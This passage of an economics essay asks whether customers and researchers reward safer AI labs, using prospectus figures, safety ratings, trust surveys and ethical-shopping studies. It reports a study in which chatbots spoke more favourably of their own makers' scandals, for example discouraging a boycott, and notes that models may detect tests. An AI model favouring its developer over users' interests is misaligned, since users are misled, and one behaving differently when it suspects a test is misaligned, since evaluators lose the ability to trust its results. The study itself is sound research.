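# Do Customers and Job-Seekers Reward Safer AI Labs?

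## What it would mean for a market to reward a safer lab

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. Governments are still working out how closely to regulate these companies. One argument for light regulation is that market pressure will make much regulation unnecessary, because customers will leave a careless lab and the best researchers will refuse to work for it. If that is right, a lab that people believe to be safer should receive a safety reward in the form of extra revenue, lower wage costs or better staff. People disagree about which lab that would be.

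The labs sell their models in three main ways. Individuals pay for a monthly chatbot subscription, software developers pay by usage to build the models into their own products, and companies and public bodies sign larger contracts. Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, gives some idea of the proportions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company took in that sum in the first half of the year, and that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 a year earlier. A few of these customers could each hurt the company by leaving, which a single subscriber could not do.

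Researchers matter out of proportion to their number. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and only some of them do research. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of its future founders worked out the "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and then led the work on GPT-3, an early large language model, while at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) recounts that some of them left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety, and they founded a competitor. Nolan reports that Anthropic now warns investors that its own employees who joined for the safety mission may leave if they come to feel the company has abandoned it.

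### Four things people call safety

Someone who prefers a "safe" lab may have any of four things in mind. User safety means protecting the person using the product, for example from privacy loss or harmful advice. Third-party safety means protecting people who are not customers, for example from misuse of a model or loss of control over it. An ethical or political stance is a position on what AI is for and who should have it. Product quality is how well the model does the job.

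People tend to mix these kinds of safety together in ordinary talk. In *Is there such thing as ethical AI?*, Griffin asks whether people should choose a chatbot the way ethical shoppers choose food or clothes, and he covers privacy, jobs, copyright, bias and violent misuse. His clearest example of unethical AI is Grok, which people used to make sexualised images of women. This was a failure of third-party safety, because the users got what they asked for and the harm fell on the women in the pictures, who need not have been customers.

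Privacy guarantees are harder to classify. They protect the user but can make everyone else less safe, because a lab that deletes conversations quickly cannot search them later for signs that someone was preparing a cyberattack. When a lab keeps conversations longer, customers notice the lost privacy but not the added security. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, along with customers' dislike of several other Claude models.

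Refusing military work is a stance, and it is little evidence of how well a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities or guards them against theft. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentary on Philipp Dubach's website, describes how Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight. Some people would count the refusal as third-party safety, since the people a weapon is aimed at are not customers. Others would count it against the company, because they think a country is safer when its armed forces have the best models. A subscriber who switches to Anthropic because they approve of the refusal is rewarding the stance, and not necessarily anything else.

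Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account in *Core views*, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. OpenAI had meanwhile launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If the delay helped anyone, it helped the public by not adding to the race, while would-be customers went without the product. Outsiders also struggle to tell a cautious delay from a product that was not ready, which is one reason to call safety a credence good, meaning something buyers cannot judge even after using the product.

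A model that makes fewer mistakes is mostly a better product, but labs often sell this as safety. When Fortune (2023) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what made Claude different, he said the company had designed it for safety and controllability, and that early business customers cared that the model did not do anything unpredictable "or make facts up". Reliability and safety do partly overlap, since avoiding a mistake such as a wrong dose of medicine also protects the user. *Core views* also notes that some techniques for making models honest and harmless are "economically valuable", and that researchers still argue over whether the most profitable of them, training on human ratings, "really" was safety research. Anthropic says it was. But a more reliable model is also more reliable for criminals, so a gain in reliability does not by itself protect third parties.

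### Who pays for a switch and who gains

The distinction between users and third parties matters because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. A customer who switches to a more private chatbot gets the added privacy. If a customer switches to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, everyone shares the benefit, but only the customer has to give up their saved history, habits, and integrations with other software.

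Suppose, with invented figures, that one customer's switch to a safer lab lowers catastrophic risk by an amount worth $8,000 in total to the world's eight billion people. That customer's share is a millionth of a dollar. Everyone who stayed with the careless lab gets the same benefit without the trouble of switching, which is free riding. So a customer who thinks only of their own interest will not switch, even though the world would gain far more than the customer would lose.

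Large customers face this problem too. Anthropic's five biggest customers each supply about 5% of its revenue on average, so the company would notice if one left. But that customer would still get only a small share of the benefit from any fall in risk, and it would probably have much more software to rebuild than a small one would. Similarly, one researcher's resignation may set back an important project, but only that researcher loses the salary.

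Investors do not close the gap either. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it includes little about the risks to the rest of us. This is roughly what one should expect, since a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares.

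A market could still reward a lab for protecting third parties, since people give to charity and refuse jobs they think are wrong. But that reward would have to come from conscience, or from customers who take quality or privacy as a sign of safety in general. Ordinary self-interest is enough for customers to reward quality or user safety.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case that customers and staff will make labs safer needs all of the following:

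1. People care enough about safety to give something up for it.
2. They can tell which lab is safer.
3. They have an acceptable alternative, and they move to it.
4. The movement lasts.
5. It is worth more to the lab than the safety costs.
6. The lab responds by becoming safer.

The argument fails if any one of these six premises is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. They are probably not independent, since people who care more will also try harder to find out, so the true figure could be higher. The premises may also hold for one kind of safety but not another, or for researchers but not customers. The sixth has a further difficulty, because a lab can respond with better advertising whether customers and staff leave or stay and press for change.

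The sixth premise does not by itself show that AI needs less regulation. A law can bind every lab, whereas a market reward might make four labs careful and leave a fifth, whose customers do not mind the risk, free to release a model that harms people who never bought from any lab. This is less worrying for user safety, because the fifth lab's customers have at least chosen it.

### When a safety measure pays

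The fifth premise is a matter of arithmetic. A safety measure is profitable if

**extra profit from customers who come or stay + savings on pay and recruitment > direct cost + profit lost through delay or restriction**

A lab saves on pay when people accept less money for work they believe in, which economists call a compensating wage differential. Safety work also has direct costs. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that the long risk reports Anthropic publishes with each model take effort "that we could have spent on pursuing maximal commercial advantage". Restricting who can use a model can also cost a lab sales. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to the first half of 2026, that is roughly $0.8 billion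 to $1.1 billion, which gives a rough idea of the sales that stricter screening would have put at stake.

This example applies the condition using invented round numbers. A lab holds back a new model for extra testing. The tests cost $40 million and the delay loses it $60 million in profit, so it has $100 million to recover. The public approves, and 500,000 people switch to its $20 monthly subscription. Running the model for them costs half of what they pay, which leaves $10 a month each, or $5 million a month in all. (By Tully's figures, Anthropic spent about half its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion out of $11.6 billion.) The lab also saves $20 million on pay and recruitment.

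| Months the switchers stay | Profit from switchers | Savings on pay and recruitment | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million | $20 million | $100 million | $65 million loss |
| 12 | $60 million | $20 million | $100 million | $20 million loss |
| 16 | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million | breaks even |
| 24 | $120 million | $20 million | $100 million | $40 million gain |

A safety measure that wins a burst of public approval is a bad investment if the new customers leave after a few months and a good one if they stay two years. News reports of a surge in sign-ups are therefore weak evidence that the measure paid off.

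Two other assumptions matter a lot. The first is that all 500,000 people came because of the testing. If half of them would have come anyway because they liked the model, the break-even point moves from 16 months to 32. The second is that the lab had to do the testing to win them. If a $10 million advertising campaign about its caution would have brought in the same people, the lab would have its money back in two months. That would be safety-washing, which means spending on the appearance of safety instead of on safety. The profit condition alone gives a lab no reason to avoid it.

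A lab may take measures that lose money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance stockholders' interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. Amodei says the company has given up revenue many times for its mission. If so, that may well have made it safer, but it is poor evidence that the market rewards safety, because a measure that paid for itself would not have been a sacrifice.

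### The race to the top

The best-known version of the claim that competition can make labs safer is Anthropic's "race to the top". The company's statement of values, in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, calls building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure systems" a collective responsibility and adds "and the market agrees". These traits mostly concern quality and user safety, where one would expect the market to agree.

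Amodei gives the fullest account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract the best people and rivals then match those practices, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Only the effect on talent is a market reward in the sense used here. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of some practice X to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic with customers.

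This first-hand testimony deserves some weight because it comes from someone who has recruited on a large scale. But he has an obvious interest in the story, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. A company that becomes interested in a practice also doesn't necessarily adopt it. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a leading lab, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

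His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues more confidently that customers will reward safety. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she told a WIRED event in December 2025, according to *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared the company's openness about its models' faults to a car maker publishing crash tests. The comparison works well for user safety, because crash tests mainly measure how well a car protects the people inside it, and buyers have every reason to care about that. It is harder to apply to the safety of people outside the car.

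Critics dispute different parts of the mechanism. Andy Matuschak, in published notes on *Core views*, objects that it doesn't discuss the incentives that push founders, funders and employees to go faster, or explain why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. The story about job candidates partly answers the second complaint. *Two Anthropics* accepts that rival labs now have similar safety frameworks but doubts that this proves much, because regulatory pressure on all the labs could have produced the same result. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as a sign that it would not slow down on its own. A month later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which counts against the second part of that reading.

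Neither of the Amodeis presents the race to the top as a substitute for law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that some of the coordination needed to slow AI development will require government support. His November essay outlines legislation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him about little besides the race to the bottom, and calls the present contest for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Karpf also points out that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. On that view, the size of any safety reward depends partly on the rules. For instance, a law that made labs disclose accidents would give customers and job-seekers more information when choosing between labs.

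## Whether customers and job applicants can tell which lab is safer

A customer who wants to reward a safer lab must first find out which lab is safer. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Repairs are the usual example, since a car owner may never learn whether the part the mechanic replaced was faulty.

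Users can look up some aspects of user safety and learn about others through experience, but some are hard or impossible for them to check. Anyone can look up whether a lab trains its models on customers' conversations, but Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found that roughly 60% of American users did not know. Users can learn from experience that a chatbot invents facts. They cannot check that the lab deleted a conversation, and someone who took bad health advice may never connect it with any later health problems.

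Third-party safety is almost entirely a credence quality, meaning one that customers cannot judge even after using the product. A model that would help a terrorist can write emails as well as one that would refuse. Customers do not see what a model does for strangers, or how well the lab guards it against theft. They can learn little from years in which nothing goes wrong, because a careless lab will probably have many such years too.

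### Lemons and reputations

"The Market for 'Lemons'", George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, explains what can happen when buyers cannot judge quality. Imagine that customers would pay $30 a month for a chatbot from a careful lab and $20 for one from a careless lab. Serving a customer costs the careful lab $26 and the careless lab $18. The extra care costs $8 and customers value it at $10, so it is worth providing. But if half the labs are careless and customers cannot tell which, they will pay only the average, $25. The careful lab then loses $1 a month on each customer while the careless lab makes $7. Once no careful labs remain and customers realise it, the price falls to $20. A careful frontier lab would be more likely to cut the safety work that customers cannot see than to close.

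In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants decided over ten rounds whether to hand a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality "lemons". With no information about quality, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slowly. Seeing each system's accuracy, without the quality of its data, helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. In the market with the most lemons, however, participants who saw both measures handed over only about 58% of their predictions, although the systems they picked were right 90% of the time.

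So even incomplete information can help buyers a lot. But buyers can eventually check accuracy against results, and the experiment did not cover harm to people other than the buyer.

The classic reply to Akerlof is that a seller who cheats will lose future sales. Klein and Leffler (1981) showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that this is enough to keep a seller honest when the price is so far above cost that the seller would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating. Honest sellers therefore need to charge a premium, and buyers who understand this should be wary of low prices.

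For a lab that might skimp on safety, a simple version of the condition is

**extra yearly profit from a reputation for care > yearly saving from skimping × interest rate ÷ yearly chance of exposure**

This assumes that customers leave the lab for good once they find out it has skimped on safety. The figures in the table are for a lab that could save $100 million a year by skimping, with an interest rate of 10%.

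| Yearly chance of exposure | Extra yearly profit needed to keep the lab careful |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

The top row matches the simplest case in Carl Shapiro's 1983 model, where buyers discover quality after one period and the premium equals the interest rate times the cost saved by cutting quality. Shapiro saw the premium as a return on the money a firm loses while building its reputation. The top rows are probably about right for restaurants and phones, but even the bottom row may be too optimistic for the risk that a model helps someone cause a catastrophe.

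Delay has a similar effect. If customers are certain to find out, but only after ten years, the lab needs about $159 million a year in extra profit to stay careful. The managers who saved the money may also have left by then.

Irreversible harm is a bigger problem for the reputation argument, because the threat of losing future customers does not work if the first clear evidence of carelessness is the disaster itself. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of labs' published safety policies, points out that aviation and similar industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that some AI harms could be too large or too permanent to learn from in this way. The argument is stronger if careless labs have many small accidents before a big one,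 because customers could then react to the small ones, provided they hear about them.

Klein and Leffler concluded that spending on a brand is a positive sign, because the seller would lose the investment if buyers caught it cheating. Griffin attributes some of Claude's ethical reputation to "simply good marketing", including a series of advertisements in late 2025. By Klein and Leffler's argument, those advertisements are some evidence of good conduct, but only if buyers would discover cheating, which they often don't with a credence good.

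### What the public ratings measure

Expert ratings could let buyers look up how safe a lab is, which they can't judge for themselves even after using its products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the most prominent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the summer edition, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

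The index mixes different kinds of safety. It has one indicator for user privacy, several for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a new one for military work. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a lab can lose credit for disagreeing about policy. A customer who cares only about privacy, or who approves of military work, could reasonably rank the companies differently.

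More fundamentally, companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify the companies' claims and that it struggles to tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. It could not assess how much companies spend protecting their models from theft because they rarely disclose this.

Two other ratings are narrower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in a middle group. Because the index measures openness, a company could score well by fully describing careless practices.

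Stelling and colleagues produced their ratings at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will handle catastrophic risks. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. But they scored only what the frameworks promise, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report that its framework had led people to expect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

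A fourth rating, by AI Lab Watch (2025), gives a fifth of its weight to preventing scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The table compares all four ratings for the five best-known frontier labs.

| Lab | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% | middle group |
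| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% | middle group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% | middle group |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% | middle group |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% | 14 out of 100 |

All four place Anthropic first of these five and xAI last. They differ on the order in between and the size of the gaps. For example, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point on SaferAI's scale and by ten on AI Lab Watch's.

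This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters read many of the same public documents, and the Future of Life Institute borrowed indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and a record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. A lab that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well on all four ratings, whether or not it is more careful.

Ratings also go out of date. SaferAI's scores above describe a framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Someone who chose a lab for its pledge could have missed the change. The institute's evidence only runs to June 3, 2026.

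### Whether anyone uses the ratings

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its index will create "reputational pressure", and the press covers it widely. But no study seems to have measured whether customers choose a lab by its safety grade. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to business readers but warned that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs. Griffin's article about choosing an ethical chatbot mentions only in a photo caption that researchers have rated the apps, and does not give the grades.

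Ratings have influenced customers' choices in other industries. Erlei and colleagues report in their review of the evidence that prominent hygiene grades shifted diners towards cleaner restaurants and improved kitchens, and that published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. Report cards for doctors and hospitals also changed patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to avoid the sickest patients. An AI safety grade is more complicated than a restaurant grade because it summarises dozens of indicators, and most of them concern risks that the customer would share with everyone else, whereas a diner who ignores a hygiene grade may get food poisoning.

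Some evidence suggests that people respond to safety information when they see it inside the product. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A label disclosing the flattery lowered their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, but the chatbot's advice swayed them about as much as it did without the label. In another experiment, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people offered close to the theoretically best price for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak, but no rating of a frontier lab comes with a similar guarantee.

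The labs' behaviour is indirect evidence of what customers reward. If customers strongly rewarded openness, labs would probably compete for the top of the transparency index, but Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low score and have little reason to aim for a high one. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions.

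Job applicants are probably better judges than customers. Many can read a technical safety report critically, and they can question their interviewers or ask friends who already work at the lab. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects hiring. But former employees may not be free to talk to applicants. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Applicants also learn much of what matters only after joining, when leaving means giving up a salary.

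### Trust in Claude and ChatGPT

People form opinions about which lab to trust even without reading ratings. Zou surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher and 41% put ChatGPT higher. Claude also ranked above Google's Gemini by 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT ranked above Gemini by 60% to 40%. The Future of Life Institute ranks the three companies in the same order, but this is weak evidence because a random order would match one time in six.

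Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that trust in a challenger "has to be earned through use". For ChatGPT, the figure was 54% among non-users and 24 points higher among users, which implies about 78%. Claude's users were therefore no more likely to trust Claude than ChatGPT's users were to trust ChatGPT, and Claude's gap was larger because fewer non-users trusted it.

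Selection may also explain the gap, since people who already trust a product are more likely to start using it and less likely to stop. By Zou's figures, about 43% of those who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. A short calculation shows that if people who trusted Claude were about two and a half times as likely to use it as people who did not, which seems quite possible, the whole gap would appear even if using Claude changed nobody's mind. Zou acknowledges that a single survey cannot separate the two explanations, and suggests following people over time.

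The comparison between Claude and ChatGPT has a similar weakness. Fewer than a third of respondents ranked both, and people with no particular opinion of Claude may have left it out, which would inflate its ranking. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-data firm with a commercial interest in how people use AI assistants. This is a reason to replicate the study, though it does not suggest a bias towards any one lab.

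Even if using Claude makes people trust it more, they would be judging what users can see, such as whether its answers are useful and its tone is sensible. Zou describes trust mainly in terms of handling sensitive information responsibly, so the rankings are at best evidence about user safety.

### Asking the chatbot

A customer might ask a chatbot whether its maker is trustworthy. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested how fair the answer would be. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and gave them to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked whether the story was correct, and others asked how the user should change their behaviour towards the company. Other AI models scored how favourable each response was in its wording, content and completeness.

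Finke and Casper measured partiality, which is how much more favourably a company's models treated that company's own scandals. They controlled for how favourable each model was in general, how bad each scandal was, and differences between prompts and between judges. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The researchers registered the method in advance.

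| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | -0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | -0.003 | -0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | -0.011 | -0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are consistent with no partiality. The effects for Anthropic and OpenAI are small on average, but some answers strongly favored the model's own developer. After reading about a customer who waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, a Claude model advised the user to keep their subscription. An OpenAI model told a user not to boycott OpenAI over a report that one of its models had invented medical applicants' grades. The researchers chose these examples as extreme cases.

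The study has several limits. The models may have suspected they were being tested, and at least 23 responses from Claude models expressed some such suspicion. The study included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. For all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at noticing tests. Finke and Casper cannot say whether the companies intended the partiality, and they did not measure whether the answers change anyone's opinion. Still, someone choosing between Claude and ChatGPT would do better to ask a model from a third company.

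### The disclosure problem

Even customers who follow the news have trouble comparing labs, because much of what they hear about a lab's failures comes from the lab itself. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted in ways they should not have. A lab that published nothing might have had fewer incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them.

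The number of incidents a lab publishes is the number that happened, times the share it noticed, times the share of those it chose to reveal. Suppose a careful lab has 20 incidents in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes all of those, for a total of 16. A careless lab has 100 incidents, notices 20% and publishes a tenth of those, for a total of two. The careful lab would look eight times as dangerous from the published figures, even though it had a fifth as many incidents.

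In economic theory, buyers can learn which sellers are worse through a process called unraveling. If sellers can easily disclose their quality and buyers can verify it, the best seller will disclose, then the second best will disclose to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on until only the worst stays silent and buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues note that this process is often incomplete in practice, because sellers reveal what flatters them and withhold the rest. With AI incidents it may hardly start, because customers don't know how many incidents a silent lab has had, and most won't notice that a report is missing.

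Ratings only partly offset this. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for reporting serious incidents, but under a separate indicator it counts publicly reported incidents and judges the company's response, so candour can raise or lower a grade. Specific promises carry a similar risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. The threat of fines encourages labs to keep their promises but also gives them a reason to promise less.

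Sales figures alone would not show how customers responded to the 2026 disclosures. The third-quarter slowdown in Anthropic's growth, for example, had several other possible causes. Isolating the disclosures' effect would require comparing customers who had heard about them with similar customers who had not.

Compulsory reporting would make comparisons between labs fairer. Food labels are a precedent. Erlei and colleagues report that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of good products use them but makers of bad ones often do not, while compulsory labels change what people buy. But a lab cannot report an incident it never noticed, so a reporting rule would still favour labs that do not look hard for incidents unless it also set a standard for monitoring.

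## What shoppers say about ethics and what they pay for it

The argument's first premise is that people care enough about safety to give something up for it. Ethical shopping is a useful comparison because researchers can compare what people say in surveys with what they buy. In a 2006 survey, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price, and more than half said they would pay an extra dollar. A few years later, Fair Trade had only a little over 3% of the retail coffee market, according to *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015). Researchers use the term attitude–behaviour gap for the difference between the ethical concern people report and what they do. The privacy paradox is a similar gap between what people say about privacy and how readily they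 give it up.

The gap has several causes. Some people give the answer that makes them look good. Others mean what they say, but don't have to spend any money in a hypothetical choice. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define "hypothetical bias" as the difference between the price people name in such a choice and the price they would actually pay. A survey question also draws attention to the farmer, whereas a shopper in a hurry may not read the packet. Those who do read it may find the price too high, or doubt that one purchase makes any difference. The remedy depends on the main cause, because a clear label can fix inattention and a lower price can win over people who care a little, but neither will change what people buy if they only said they cared to look good.

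### The coffee experiment

Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether a Fair Trade label increased coffee sales in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. For four weeks, half the stores put the label on the bins of two popular coffees. The other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's brand name. Then the stores swapped labels for another four weeks. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. The coffee and its price stayed the same throughout, so the difference should reflect the Fair Trade message alone.

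In a second experiment, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, held steady when its price rose 8%, from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper coffee, a blend, fell by about 30% when its price rose 9%, from $10.99 to $11.99. Some of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee priced at $10.99, which had no Fair Trade label.

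Past sales promotions suggest that, without the sign, an 8% price increase would have cut sales of the French roast by about a third, so its buyers were much more tolerant of a price rise they thought would help farmers. Buyers of the blend were about as sensitive to price as usual. The French roast result is imprecise, and sales could plausibly have fallen by as much as 13%, but that is still much less than a third. The researchers had no data on individual customers, so they could not say who the more generous buyers were.

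In an earlier test at a New York store, Hiscox and Smyth also found that an ethical label substantially increased sales (*Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*). Hainmueller and colleagues, who include Hiscox, consider that design weaker because it could not separate the effect of the label's message from the effects of other differences between products or weeks.

Larger reviews report higher figures, but many of the studies they pool rely on surveys or hypothetical choices. *The Role of the Beneficiary in Willingness to Pay* (Tully and Winer, 2014) combined more than 80 papers and found that people would pay an average premium of 16.8% for socially responsible products, and that 60% would pay extra. People would pay more to help other people than to help the environment.

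*To label or not to label?* (Andreani, Tur-Cardona and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, covers 173 papers on food. Ingredients Network's *Which sustainability-related labels are consumers willing to pay a premium for?* (2025) reports that the average premium was 29%, but 59% for animal welfare labels and 12% for carbon footprints. The researchers think shoppers also take animal welfare as a sign of quality. If so, they pay part of the 59% for better meat. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like a carbon footprint, since it is hard to picture and lowering it does not improve the product.

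Evidence about purchases is less encouraging. Green Queen's *Eco-Labels Aren’t As Effective As We Think* describes a review of 49 studies with over 150,000 customers. Labels showing a food's climate impact had a small to moderate effect on what people bought, and the effect shrank when the researchers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

### What happens to a company's sales

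A frontier lab is more likely to have a general reputation for care than a label on each product. *Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (Meier, Servaes and colleagues, 2026) studied how such reputations affect sales. It used barcode records from about 24,000 American stores between 2008 and 2019 to compare companies' sales of similar products in the same county as their social and environmental ratings changed. A typical improvement in a company's rating was followed by a 5.8% rise in sales the next year. Prices did not clearly change, so the companies gained by selling more.

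A 5.8% rise in sales would be a useful but limited reward for a lab. If half of each extra dollar went to serving customers, the rise would pay for safety work costing up to about 3% of the lab's original revenue.

The study cannot rule out that companies improved in other ways when their ratings rose. But Meier and colleagues found that sales fell after bad social or environmental news and not before it, as one would expect if customers were reacting to the news. They doubt that shoppers follow the ratings. The link between ratings and sales was stronger for companies that advertised more, and advertising mainly made people aware of a company's strengths. A lab that did careful work but never advertised it might therefore get little of the reward.

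Christensen and colleagues (2023) found that most revelations of bad conduct did not change sales. Customers reacted only to the roughly 3% of events that were severe and had unusually heavy news coverage. Meier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to Christensen's sample, in which the average company was small, private and foreign, so shoppers would struggle to connect it with a product. Frontier labs are famous, so the more favourable study, by Meier and colleagues, is the better guide in this respect. But both studies are about groceries and similar goods, and Meier and colleagues warn against applying their results to sales between businesses.

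Sales growth for ethical products is weaker evidence. Kronthal-Sacco, Van Holt and Whelan found that sales of American products with sustainability claims on the package grew faster than sales of conventional ones between 2013 and 2018 (*Sustainable Purchasing Patterns and Consumer Responsiveness to Sustainability Marketing Messages*). But companies choose which products carry the claims, and they may choose the ones they already expect to sell well.

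### Paying to avoid harming a stranger

Store data do not show how much harm buyers thought they were preventing. In 2015 the economists Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao published a laboratory experiment in which buyers knew exactly how much harm they could prevent. The experiment used points worth real money. In each round a buyer could buy one product, which was worth 50 points to them. A harmful version cost the seller nothing to make but took 60 points from another participant, who could neither buy nor sell. A harmless version cost 10 points to make.

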